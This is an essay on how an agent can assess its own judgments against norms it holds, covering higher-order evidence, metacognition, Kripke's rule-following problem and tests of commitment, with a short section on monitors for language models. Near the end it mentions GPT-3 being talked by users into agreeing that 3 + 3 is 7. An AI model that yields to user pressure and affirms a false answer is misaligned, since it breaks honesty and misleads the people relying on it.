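# How an agent can judge whether its own judgments meet the norms it holds

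## What does it mean for an agent to judge its own judgments?

In self-assessment, an agent checks one of its own judgments against a standard it accepts. Philosophers call anything that forms beliefs and acts on them an agent, and their usual example is a human being. The philosopher David Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes a medical resident who diagnoses a patient, learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours, and lowers his confidence in the diagnosis until he can recheck it. Most work on such cases belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and of what makes a belief reasonable. Descartes had the same worry centuries ago, and rejected proofs he had once accepted because other people blunder even in simple geometry and he was as prone to error as anyone. Whiting quotes this passage in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* as typical of sceptical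 thought. The current debate grew out of a narrower question about what two equally capable people should believe when they share all their evidence and still disagree.

A common example in this literature comes from Christensen's *Rational Reflection* (2010) and is retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*. A pilot flying alone in a small plane to a wilderness airstrip wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach a different strip 50 miles further on. She checks the relevant factors, concludes that she has a fair bit more than the safety minimum, and starts her turn. Then she notices that the altimeter reads 10,825 feet. From about 10,000 feet upwards, pilots have to consider hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the brain. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, warns them that it comes on with few signs, and lists both impaired judgment and euphoria among the symptoms.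 The pilot feels perfectly clear-headed, but that shouldn't reassure her, because she might well feel the same way if she were hypoxic.

### The parts of a self-assessment

We can distinguish five things in the cockpit example. The *first-order judgment* is that the plane has enough fuel for the further strip, which is a judgment about the world and not about the pilot's own mind. The *norm* is the standard she thinks that judgment should meet, here something like "believe what the instrument readings support". The *self-assessment* begins when she reads the altimeter and asks whether her reasoning met the norm. It ends in a *verdict*, here that her reasoning quite possibly did not. Any *revision* comes after that. She might become less confident about the fuel, redo the sum, or turn back towards the original strip.

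Each of these can go wrong, or fail to happen, independently of the rest. If the pilot makes an arithmetic mistake but the tank happens to hold enough fuel anyway, her first-order judgment is true but still breaches the norm. Her judgment can also meet the norm and be false, as when she reasons flawlessly from a stuck gauge. The verdict can be mistaken too. In his 2021 lecture *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen calls the pilot Amelia and stipulates that the altitude has not affected her and that her calculation is perfect. Her doubt about the calculation is then reasonable but wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether she should still revise her judgment, but Christensen thinks she should.

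An agent can also revise a judgment without assessing herself. Someone who expects sun tomorrow and then sees an updated forecast of rain should change her mind, but she has learned nothing bad about her earlier thinking, which may have been right for the evidence she had. If she instead finds out that her weather predictions have been too optimistic for years, she should again expect less sun, but this time because of a fault in her own thinking.

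A verdict is also more than an estimate of reliability. In the version of the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, the pilot knows that people doing such calculations at her altitude get the right answer only half the time. She could accept that statistic as a fact about herself without criticizing her reasoning. It becomes a criticism once she connects it to a standard. Elga (2008), from whom Christensen adapted the example, makes the connection explicit in *Lucky to be rational*, where he treats evidence of hypoxia as evidence that the pilot has reasoned in ways she herself thinks are no good.

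The pilot's confidence can fall without disappearing, so we need a way to describe degrees of belief. A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. For example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident that some possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences are harder to judge because they can be too high or too low, and a person may suspect that hers is off without knowing which way.

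Christensen illustrates this with two people who each have a credence of 0.7 that the next US president will be a Democrat. Ava strongly doubts that 0.7 is exactly what her evidence supports, because the evidence is messy and wishful thinking or protective pessimism may have influenced her. But she has no idea whether her credence is too high or too low, so she can reasonably keep it. Brayden, a staunch Republican, learns that he almost always overestimates the chance of outcomes he dislikes and never underestimates it, so he should lower his credence. Christensen argues that the pilot also has reason to think her credence is too high, even though nobody has suggested that thin air makes people overestimate their fuel in particular. She started out extremely confident, so the right credence could not be much higher than hers but could easily be a lot lower.

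### Doubting the conclusion and doubting the reasoning

Suppose the pilot never looks at the altimeter, but glances out of the window and sees fuel leaking from the tank. She should stop believing that she can reach the further strip, and she can do so without considering her own competence, because the leak is evidence about how much fuel she has. The possibility of hypoxia, which her altitude raises, is not by itself evidence about the fuel.

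Epistemologists usually describe the contrast in John Pollock's terms. A *defeater* is information that makes it unreasonable to go on holding a conclusion, and Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds. For example, someone sees many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that some are not. His testimony is a *rebutting* defeater, a reason to think her conclusion false. Next Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an *undercutting* defeater of the inference from "Herbert says so" to "it is so", because it takes away her reason for relying on Herbert's word. It gives her no reason to think Herbert is wrong about swans, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

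The leak, then, is rebutting evidence. The altimeter reading works more like Simon's remark, except that the source whose competence is in doubt is the pilot herself rather than Herbert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accordingly classes it as undercutting, but it differs from ordinary undercutting evidence because it gives only the pilot a reason for doubt. In an ordinary case, an observer sees a piece of cloth that looks red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. That news gives everyone who relied on the cloth's appearance a reason to doubt its color. But a colleague on the ground who worked from the same readings as the pilot to the same answer can know her altitude and still believe that the plane has enough fuel.

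Christensen illustrates this with a simple case. Volunteers in an experiment take a drug that ruins the logical reasoning of 80% of people but leaves them feeling normal. One volunteer gets a practice question: all bulls are fierce, and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, so what follows? He correctly answers that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then the experimenters reveal that the drug was already in his coffee. Christensen argues that his confidence should drop sharply, even if he is among the 20% the drug doesn't affect. Yet a friend who knows about both the puzzle and the drugged coffee has no reason to doubt the answer. The two have the same information but should end up with different beliefs, which is not how evidence normally works. One could explain the difference by counting "I am the one who drank the coffee" as further evidence that only the volunteer has. Christensen doesn't object to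 that, but he thinks doing so acknowledges the oddity without removing it.

Information of this sort is *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about whether one's reasoning was sound rather than about the question itself. Altitude and drugs are vivid examples, but tiredness, bias and disagreement are far more common sources. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, as they have done for years with equal success. One gets \$43 a share and the other \$45. The second friend's answer is ordinary evidence that the share is \$45, and also higher-order evidence for the first that he may have made a mistake. Whiting defines higher-order evidence more broadly, as any evidence about one's evidence, including evidence about what evidence one has and how strong it is. The pilot's case doesn't need this broader definition, because she can see the readings clearly and her trouble concerns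 her ability to assess them.

Whether higher-order evidence is a special case of undercutting or a third kind of defeater is partly a question of terminology. Schechter lists it separately in *Rational Defeat Beyond Belief*. The best reason for doing so is Richard Feldman's argument, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject. Someone who learns about a red lamp can still think that looking red is generally a good sign of being red, and that she responded properly to what she saw before she knew about the lamp. The pilot loses both assurances, because she has to wonder whether the readings ever supported her conclusion and whether she handled them properly.

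### The norms an agent may hold

A verdict is always relative to some norm, and an agent can hold several. The norm in the pilot's case so far is *fit with the evidence*. In Whiting's example, a detective's clues in a murder case point to the butler's innocence. If she concluded from those clues that he was guilty, she would breach this norm even if he was the murderer.

*Consistency* concerns how an agent's judgments relate to one another. Christensen describes a case in which Amelia gets a note from a reliable friend stating two facts. The first is that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla was not. The second is that either Kayla was born in May, or Layla and Lola both were. So if Karla was born in May, Kayla was not, and Layla and Lola both were. Someone who accepted both facts and also believed that Karla was born in May and Layla was not would hold inconsistent beliefs, regardless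 of when the four were actually born.

The counterpart for credences is *coherence*, which means obeying the laws of probability. For instance, if exactly one of three possibilities must hold, a person's credences in them must be non-negative and add up to 1. A coherent person must also be at least as confident of a conclusion as of all the premises that entail it being true. If Amelia has a credence of 0.9 that both facts on the note are true, she needs a credence of at least 0.9 in what follows from them.

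*Accuracy* means getting things right. The over-optimistic weather predictor falls short of it because too often she expects sun and it doesn't appear. Christensen gives a reason to distinguish accuracy from fit with the evidence, which is that thinkers are fallible in two ways. Their evidence is limited, and they make mistakes in handling it. Either can make a judgment inaccurate, but only mishandling the evidence makes a judgment fit it poorly. A single wrong forecast may therefore be nobody's fault, though a long run of errors in the same direction is harder to excuse.

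*Rules of conduct* apply to judgments about what to do. The US federal regulation *§ 91.151 Fuel requirements for flight in VFR conditions* (eCFR) prohibits anyone from beginning a flight under visual flight rules without enough fuel to reach the first intended landing point and then fly at normal cruising speed for at least another 30 minutes by day or 45 minutes at night. A pilot who decides to set off by day with a 20-minute reserve would probably arrive safely, but she doesn't need to judge that to compare her decision with the rule and see that it falls short.

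An agent that holds more than one of these norms may be unable to satisfy them all. Suppose Amelia reasons her way to the conclusion about Karla and Layla in flight, then sees from the altimeter that she may be hypoxic. Hypoxia is a reason to distrust her logic but not her friend's note. So she becomes less confident of the conclusion while remaining just as confident of the two facts that entail it, which makes her credences incoherent. Christensen thinks this is still the more rational course for her, but that it leaves something wrong with her beliefs.

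### Judge and judged

The pilot could check a colleague's arithmetic with her own, but if she doubts her own, she is, in Christensen's phrase, "both judge and judged". She has to check her arithmetic with the same ability she doubts, at least until she lands or reaches someone on the radio.

Christensen imagines Amelia reasoning that the readings indicate she has enough fuel, that this is the answer she reached, and that the altitude therefore hasn't spoiled her calculation, whatever it may do to other people. Given that her calculation is perfect, every step is true, but the argument is worthless as a check because it relies on the arithmetic in question. It is surprisingly hard to say exactly what is wrong with it. Christensen notes that the parallel argument in the drug case isn't circular in the textbook sense, since none of its premises presupposes that the reasoner is unimpaired. But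 he also imagines videotapes of drugged volunteers who hotly insist that they must be immune because they can just see that their absurd answers are correct, and a hypoxic pilot could likewise give Amelia's argument word for word.

Christensen's remedy is for Amelia to judge how reliable she is without using the reasoning that the altimeter has put in doubt. She can use what she knows about altitude and about how often pilots go wrong, but not the fuel calculation. This is a considerable drawback, because in her case the calculation is sound and would have answered her question.

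The remedy also takes some thinking to apply. The pilot has to remember what hypoxia does, estimate how likely it is that she has it, and decide how far to lower her confidence, and hypoxia could also impair this reasoning. Elga assumes in a footnote, for simplicity, that hypoxia does not interfere with the pilot's reasoning about how to respond to the news of hypoxia, but a real pilot cannot assume that.

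## What must an agent be able to represent to assess its own reasoning?

The pilot must be able to think about her fuel calculation before she can doubt it. A simpler agent could believe that the tank holds enough fuel and act sensibly on that belief without being able to evaluate it. In *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency* (2007), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes this as the difference between being rational and being able to reason.

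### Rationality without reasoning

His example is a robot that stands on a table and keeps cylinders upright. When a cylinder falls over, the robot has to register its size, distance and orientation, then roll over to it, grip it and lift it. The state that tracks the fallen cylinder works like a belief, and the state that keeps the robot at the job until the cylinder is standing works like a goal. The robot is rational if its beliefs follow its evidence, are consistent with one another, and lead it to act in ways that would achieve its goal if those beliefs were true. If a well-built robot had registered a cylinder as fallen and then saw it upright, it would drop the old belief because it was wired to do so, not because it had noticed a conflict.

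So the robot can have consistent beliefs without being able to ask whether they are consistent. Suppose a person watching the table believes that every cylinder has fallen, and also believes that the red cylinder is standing. To check whether these beliefs are consistent, she has to think about the two propositions rather than the cylinders. She asks whether both could be true, and comes to believe that they could not. Pettit calls this new belief a *meta-propositional attitude* because it is about propositions. It must also dispose her to give up one of the old beliefs, or at least to look at the table again. Reasoning, in this sense, means deliberately asking such questions in order to improve one's attitudes.

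Some assessments of reasoning require little self-knowledge. The thought "those two claims can't both be true" is about the claims and not about anyone's mind, so a person could in principle have it without having a concept of belief. The pilot needs more than this to conclude that her own reasoning may have gone wrong. She has to represent it as reasoning and as hers, and connect it with a standard.

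Pettit thinks that even the simpler check needs language, or some other system of symbols, because nobody can see a proposition or point at one. With language, a person can write down "the red one is standing", put it next to another sentence, and ask whether the two are compatible. This is a plausible account of how people do the check, but it doesn't rule out that some creature does it without symbols.

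He also concedes that the new belief is only a further, fallible check. The person may judge two compatible claims to be inconsistent. Or she may see a real conflict and still believe both claims, because only her ordinary mental make-up ensures that one belief affects the others. Adding more beliefs doesn't help, for a reason that goes back to Lewis Carroll. Shea explains in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* that if a thinker needs a belief that her conclusion follows from her premises, that belief becomes another premise, and she then has to recognize that the conclusion follows from the enlarged set. At some point she has to draw the conclusion without a further belief that it follows.

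### Self-evaluation by feeling

The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks that much self-evaluation involves no beliefs about one's own thinking. Her usual example is a person who can't yet recall a name but feels sure of knowing it. The person can't have checked the name itself, having not yet retrieved it. According to Proust's *How does metacognition work?*, some features of the search predict success, such as how much effort it takes and how familiar the cue seems. The brain has learned from past searches which features go with success, and it produces a stronger or weaker feeling of knowing accordingly. Based on that feeling, the person keeps trying or gives up.

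*Metacognition* is monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Proust calls it *procedural* when it relies on feelings, and *analytic* or conceptual when the agent makes judgments about its own mind using concepts such as belief and memory. The argument for treating these as separate abilities relies largely on studies of young children and animals. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, describes an experiment she ran with Markus Paulus and Beate Sodian on three-and-a-half-year-olds. The children learned pairs of animals and objects, picked the right partner for each item from four options, and rated their confidence on a scale of five smileys. Their explicit ratings were no higher for correct answers, but they looked longer at the confident smileys when they had remembered correctly.

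Goupil and Kouider got a similar result with infants of 12 and 18 months. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, and after a delay the infant pointed to a box and searched it. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the length of the search showed how willing the infant was to persist. Persistence depended on whether the infant had pointed to the right box as well as on the delay. If it had depended only on the strength of the memory, it should have varied only with the delay. None of these infants could have said they were confident, and few developmental psychologists would credit them with a concept of belief.

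In many animal experiments, the animal can decline a hard question in return for a small but certain reward. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, doubts that results of this kind show self-evaluation. Monkeys that decline the right questions may be responding to their own uncertainty, but they may just be judging the questions to be hard. The psychologist Josef Perner compares judging that a question is hard to judging that a room is hot, which is a judgment about the room even though it depends on the state of one's body.

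Kepecs and Mainen had rats identify the dominant smell in a mixture and then wait several seconds for a reward, with the option of giving up and starting again. Even with the same mixture, the rats' willingness to wait differed between right and wrong choices, so they can't have been responding only to how hard that mixture is in general. But a rat might find the same mixture harder on one occasion than on another, and respond to that. Langland-Hassan accepts that difficulty in this sense depends on the animal's own engagement with the question. He suggests treating it as an ingredient of self-knowledge, which a creature with the right concepts could use by following the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you don't know the answer".

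He also worries that the term "metacognition" could become too broad. The brain constantly predicts and corrects the body's movements, so if metacognition required only that one process adjust another, swatting a fly would count. Proust answers that metacognition controls activities whose purpose is to get information. When someone squints to read a sign, she is trying to see better, and her squinting reflects a judgment of sorts about how well she sees. Her pupils also adjust to the light, but on Proust's account they do so to protect the eye, so that adjustment doesn't count. This answer excludes swatting a fly, but it leaves open whether keeping track of how hard it is to get information amounts to assessing oneself.

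### What feelings can assess

Shea proposes that each step in conscious reasoning also comes with a feeling of reliability, which rises or falls with experience of that type of step. For example, suppose that if a card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. Told that a card is green at the top, most people move smoothly to "it is red at the bottom". Now suppose that if a card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. Told that a card isn't yellow at the bottom, most people move less smoothly to "it isn't blue at the top", although this follows just as surely. If Shea is right, a pattern of inference that keeps producing contradictions comes to feel less reliable, even to a thinker who has never formed a belief about whether it is valid. This is still a hypothesis, since the experiments he cites mostly measure how right a conclusion feels, not how a particular step feels.

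If he is right, feelings can respond to inconsistency by making a person wary of a type of inference, but they don't show her which of her beliefs conflict or which to give up. They also bear mainly on accuracy and reliability. A feeling of uncertainty may lead a pilot to suspect that her sum is wrong, but it can't show her that a 20-minute fuel reserve breaches a rule requiring 30.

Feelings also mislead people in unfamiliar territory. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost \$1.10. The right answer is 5 cents. The wrong answer feels right because it comes so easily. Students can learn to distrust that feeling in a test, but only by thinking about the feeling and when it goes wrong, which is analytic metacognition. The pilot can't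 trust her feeling of clear-headedness either, and the altimeter helps her only because she can connect altitude with how well she is thinking.

Analytic metacognition has its own weaknesses. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith, whose objections Shea discusses, points to evidence that bias and self-serving explanations often lead deliberate reflection astray. Reflection is also slow, and its verdict may not change a habit. Someone who has concluded that a type of argument is faulty may use it again in conversation the next day. Shea suggests that this is why feelings are useful to reflective thinkers too. If her verdict makes the argument feel less reliable, she is more likely to pause the next time, even if she doesn't remember the objection.

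The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Pettit explains what it takes to ask a question about one's beliefs, and Proust explains how an agent can respond to the quality of its thinking without asking anything. The remaining dispute is about whether creatures without symbols can do more than Pettit allows, and whether what they do should count as self-assessment. Langland-Hassan points out that nobody seems to have a non-verbal test for analytic metacognition, which makes it hard to say what the concepts add beyond the ability to describe one's mind in words. The strongest evidence against Pettit's claim about language would be an animal without symbols that acquired two conflicting beliefs separately and investigated the conflict before acting on either. An animal that revised a belief only after its action failed wouldn't be evidence against the claim, since the robot could do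 the same.

### A court with inconsistent findings

Individual agents can often rely on their make-up to keep their beliefs roughly consistent. Pettit argues that groups usually can't, and illustrates this with a problem that legal scholars call the doctrinal paradox. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law says that he is liable if and only if he had a contractual obligation and broke it. The judges vote on each question.

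| | Was there an obligation? | Was there a breach? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. B thinks there was an obligation but no breach, C thinks the reverse, and both correctly conclude that the defendant isn't liable. But if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that there was an obligation, that there was a breach, and that the defendant isn't liable, which contradicts the law that all three judges accept.

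Christian List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the problem affects many voting rules besides majority voting. Suppose a rule must accept any combination of consistent individual opinions, give every member equal weight, and settle each proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition. No such rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments when the questions are connected as they are here.

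The court therefore has to look at its own findings. Pettit describes a procedure in which members take a provisional vote on each issue and then compare the result with what the group has already accepted. Here, the judges would find that "not liable" conflicts with the two earlier findings. They could hold the defendant liable, although two of the three think he isn't. Or they could keep "not liable" and withdraw one of the earlier findings, each of which two judges supported. Either way, the court makes its judgments consistent by accepting one that most of its members reject.

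This only works if the court gets feedback about its own commitments. If the judges vote on the three questions on different days and nobody keeps a record, they may never discover the inconsistency. Their feelings won't alert them to it, since no judge holds inconsistent beliefs and each may be right to feel comfortable with their own view. Someone has to check whether the court's findings could all be true together, and the court has to be disposed to act on the answer. The group therefore has to do what the robot can't, with its members thinking on its behalf.

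### Separating the reasoner from the monitor

Designers of computational agents often give the job of assessing reasoning to a separate component. Their usual model comes from the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, who in 1990 described memory as having an *object level* and a *meta level*. When someone tries to recall a name, for example, the object level searches for it, while the meta level estimates how the search is going and decides whether to continue. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes information flowing up to the meta level and decisions flowing down to the object level, with only the meta level containing a model of the other.

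*Meta-R1* (2025) applies this to language models by having one model work on a problem while a second plans how much effort to use, intervenes along the way and decides when to stop. Whether a single language model can assess its own outputs is a separate question.

A monitor that only estimates progress does not check reasoning against a norm. Kennedy (2022), in *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support*, proposes an assistant that stores ethical norms explicitly and compares a user's options with them. For example, it might ask whether a product the user wants to buy contains disposable plastic, and explain any violation it finds. In that example, the assistant judges the user's plans rather than its own. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, sketch an agent that checks itself, with one loop that can block a planned action and another that looks for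 inconsistencies within and between its models of the world. Because the agent represents its norms separately, it can apply a new norm without first relearning how to make decisions. Both works propose designs but give no evidence that such agents judge well.

Monitoring is of little use without control, such as the ability to block an action. In an engineered system, this control corresponds to Pettit's requirement that the agent be disposed to adjust. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) implements it by pairing a model's self-assessments with a learned rule that acts on them.

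The monitor doesn't have to be a separate component. A systematic review, *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), found that 54.1% of the architectures it covered use the two-level design, while nearly a fifth have no distinct meta level and process representations of their own thinking with the same mechanisms as everything else. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues favor the single-level approach in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025). They propose that the agent put explicit representations of its own abilities and processes into working memory and reason about them with the skills it already has. This avoids the need for a separate monitor, but it means that the agent, like the pilot, has to judge itself.

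A separate monitor might not share a fault in the reasoner, but it can have faults of its own. Some designs in the review therefore add more levels, each monitoring the one below, in principle without end. The designs that follow Nelson and Narens stop at one meta level and deliberately leave it unmonitored.

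## What makes a judgment a deviation from a norm the agent holds?

Checking a judgment against a norm makes sense only if there is a fact about which norm the agent holds. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argued that such facts are hard to find, even for a norm as familiar as the rule for addition. Without them, it is unclear what could make anyone's judgment a mistake.

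### Addition and quaddition

Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because she has always used "plus" to mean *quaddition*, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Her past sums fit quaddition as well as they fit addition. If she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, what makes 125 the right answer?

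Kripke himself calls the sceptic's suggestion wild, but it is hard to name the fact that refutes it, even though the sceptic lets the agent assume a perfect memory and complete access to her own mind. She might recall an instruction, such as "put the two heaps together and count the lot", but the sceptic will say that by "count" she meant something that matches counting only for small heaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists other candidates that Kripke rejects, including mental images and a special feeling of meaning addition.

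Mistakes seem impossible if her norm is whatever she is disposed to do, though this view does explain why she counts as adding: she would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, he adds the nines to get 18, writes down the 8, forgets to carry the 1, adds the two tens and answers 28. We want to say that he is adding badly. But if his dispositions fix his rule, he is perfectly following a different rule, addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. The same reasoning would excuse any regular error, and also a one-off slip if what counts is the person's disposition at that moment.

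A person's dispositions also cover only a limited range of cases. Nobody is disposed to give the sum of two numbers that would take more than a lifetime to read, so dispositions can't distinguish addition from a function that differs from it only for such numbers. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, sets out the further objection that if a speaker is disposed to use a word in a certain way, it follows at most that she will use it that way, not that she should.

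### Replies to the sceptic

Some philosophers still appeal to dispositions but idealize them. Simon Blackburn points out that a fragile glass would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before anyone got it there. Perhaps people likewise have dispositions that extend to sums they will never reach. In a later paper, Boghossian objects that the glass could break there without any change in its nature, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean she has the potential to be world champion.

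Jared Warren's version counts only the answers a person gives when she is clear-headed, not drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering fumes. She means addition if she nearly always gives the sum in those conditions and the share of other answers approaches zero as the number of questions grows. This would let us call a hypoxic pilot's wrong sum an error. It doesn't help with Smith if he forgets to carry even when he is sober and rested.

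The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also objects, more generally, that a clear-headed person who gave the sum every time might mean some quus-like function and be wrong every time. Warren could reply that on his theory such a person means addition. But he would then need to give the sceptic a reason to prefer that theory to one on which her answers are wrong. He can't give as his reason that she means addition, because that is what he set out to explain.

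Kripke's own reply, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to stop looking for a fact about the individual and describe when other people may say that someone is adding. They may say it of Smith if he agrees with them on enough sums, especially simple ones, and if his wrong answers look like miscalculations rather than something bizarre like 5. His answer of 28 is a mistake because they get 38 and he otherwise calculates as they do. This practice is useful, for instance to a shopper who wants five apples from a grocer who counts as she does. But it has its own norms about when to say that someone is adding, and if there are no facts about which rules people follow, there are none about whether they follow these norms. A community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask whether it has been quadding all along.

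Others treat normativity as basic. On this view, meaning addition is a state we can't explain in more fundamental terms. Kripke thought this desperate because it leaves the state mysterious, while Boghossian and others reply that Kripke never showed that facts about meaning must reduce to something else. Hannah Ginsborg offers a partial explanation. She thinks someone who means addition is disposed to give certain answers and also takes them to be appropriate, without relying on a prior grasp of a rule. The encyclopedia's objection is that more than one rule might fit the answers a person takes to be appropriate. Smith's case is also a problem for this view, since 28 presumably seems appropriate to him as he writes it down, although it would stop seeming so if a friend pointed out the missing ten.

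None of these replies has won general agreement. Even without answering the sceptic, we can ask how Smith, who holds the norm of addition but breaches it, differs from someone who doesn't hold it at all. We can look for the difference in how he responds to his friend.

### Holding a norm and conforming to it

A person can conform to a norm without following it. Hlobil, in *Intrinsic Responsibility for Rule-Following*, gives the example of someone who behaves politely by luck. Someone else might follow the same rule of politeness but fail to conform to it because he applies it wrongly. Hlobil also thinks that some attitudes require a person to accept that he answers to a norm. On his view, a man who seems to believe something never believed it if, on learning that it is false, he sincerely replies that no norm of truth applies to what he was doing.

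Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, gives a more general account of holding a norm, which he calls having a *commitment*. A person can have a commitment even if she often fails to live up to it. This makes commitments different from dispositions, which ought to show themselves in suitable conditions. If a glass survives one hard blow after another, for example, we should doubt that it is fragile. To have a commitment, a person must be prepared to accept criticism and try to do better, perhaps by building better habits, when she notices that she has fallen short. She needn't have noticed the failure yet, as long as she would respond in this way if she did.

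By this standard Smith holds the norm of addition if he accepts his friend's correction and tries to remember to carry. If he sincerely said that he had never been trying to get 38, his answer would not be a mistake in addition, because he would have been doing something else. The standard also fits cases where people know what they should do but don't do it. Nye (2009), in *Ethics, Fitting Attitudes, and Practical Reason*, describes someone who thinks she ought to get out of bed when the alarm rings but stays there. Nye adds that such cases stand out because they are exceptions, and that our judgments about what we should do normally put some pressure on what we do. If a person's readiness to do better never affected what she did, it would be hard to distinguish from lip service.

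One might object that readiness to accept criticism is just another disposition. Bilgrami allows that commitments may involve dispositions to improve one's other dispositions, but denies that they are only that. Someone can know that she is disposed to do something and still sensibly ask whether she ought to. In any case, his condition doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, because Smith's friends can correct him only on sums that somebody can do.

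The philosopher Calvin Normore raises a different worry, that he seems to have commitments to his family that he never undertook, and others that he undertook but doesn't acknowledge. Perhaps people are bound by more norms than they would accept criticism for breaking. The fuel rule, for example, applies even to a pilot who thinks it is nonsense. But she won't count breaking it as her own mistake, so she doesn't hold the norm in the sense that matters for self-assessment.

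### Commitment as the capacity to adapt

Willingness to accept criticism is easy to fake. When asked for a room with no elephant, some image generators have drawn one with an elephant, apologized when the user complained, and then drawn another elephant. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) uses this example in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* and proposes a way to test whether an agent is committed to a norm without relying on what it says or identifying its beliefs. He wants to know when AI systems can be responsible for what they do, but intends the test for people and animals as well.

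The test uses the idea of resource-rationality from cognitive science. A *constraint* is any material fact about a system that makes a given goal harder to achieve, such as limited memory or hunger. A strategy is *resource-rational* if no other strategy available under the same constraints would achieve the goal better. Any system is resource-rational relative to a long enough list of constraints, because the list can include whatever material facts explain why the system does no better. Fleig-Goldstein therefore asks what happens when the constraints change. For example, a rule of thumb may work well for a chess program that looks five moves ahead but badly for one that can look fifty moves ahead. If we give the program the greater range, it is still resource-rational if it switches to a better method, but not if it keeps the old rule of thumb.

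Fleig-Goldstein calls the ability to remain resource-rational when constraints change a *meta-reflective capacity*. The capacity is unbounded if the system would remain resource-rational after a change to any of its constraints, and bounded if this holds for only some of them. The change has to affect how hard the task is. For example, a student who usually takes an hour over a test has adapted if they do equally well in 45 minutes, but doing equally well on paper of a different color requires no adaptation. His central claim is that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has this capacity toward that goal. The experimenter chooses the goal, so testing for commitment doesn't require knowing what the system is trying to do.

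The test also yields a measure of how strong a commitment is. A commitment's *bounds* are the constraints under which the agent no longer does as well as possible. One commitment is stronger than another if its bounds are a proper subset of the other's. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are vegans. Ana would eat meat only if she were starving, Cara only to avoid offending a host, and Ben in either situation. Ana and Cara are each more committed than Ben, because each would eat meat in only one of the two situations in which he would. But the definition doesn't rank Ana against Cara, since neither set of bounds contains the other.

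Fleig-Goldstein also describes two people who would both eat meat if they were starving on a desert island. The first thinks it would be wrong but couldn't hold out. The second accepts a form of veganism with an exception for survival. Eating the meat would be a deviation only for the first. Fleig-Goldstein suggests we could tell them apart by training their self-control or giving them a drug that increased their grit. This might get the first person to refuse the meat, but it wouldn't change what the second does, because she is already following her norm. He also suggests vegan documentaries, but they are a less reliable test because one could persuade the second person to drop her exception. She would then refuse the meat because her norm had changed, not because she had overcome a weakness.

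### Is the capacity necessary and sufficient?

Fleig-Goldstein argues that the capacity is sufficient for commitment because being committed means pursuing a goal persistently despite setbacks and improving when possible, and a system with the capacity does both. He accepts some odd consequences. A toaster that fetched bread when it ran out, and ordered more when the bread box was empty, would be committed to toasting. Even a stream that finds its way around obstacles might be weakly committed to reaching low ground. He defends these consequences by saying that commitments come in degrees and that weak ones don't make a system responsible.

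The difference between a stream and a person doesn't seem to be only one of degree, though. If a boulder stops the stream, the stream hasn't made a mistake. Some strong cases of adaptation don't look like commitments either. An addict might hate his addiction but find a way to get the drug however little money or time he has. By Fleig-Goldstein's test he is strongly committed to getting it, yet he regards each success as a failure. Fleig-Goldstein could accept this result, as he does for someone who recycles only to fool people into thinking him virtuous. He could say that the addict has a commitment to the drug alongside others. But then an agent can have a commitment without counting its own breaches as mistakes, and counting them as mistakes was what distinguished holding a norm from conforming to it.

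Fleig-Goldstein considers a related objection, that committed agents must also be prepared to admit their failures. He replies that the sincerity of an apology depends on further commitments, such as honesty, and that recognizing an error as an error requires meta-reflection. But his definition covers only how well a system performs, and a system might perform well without recognizing anything as an error. For example, users could often get the language model GPT-3 to agree that 3 + 3 was 7, while the later GPT-4 stuck to 6. Fleig-Goldstein counts this as a limited commitment to the norms of arithmetic. GPT-4's answers show that it was harder to mislead, but not whether it would have treated 7 as its own mistake.

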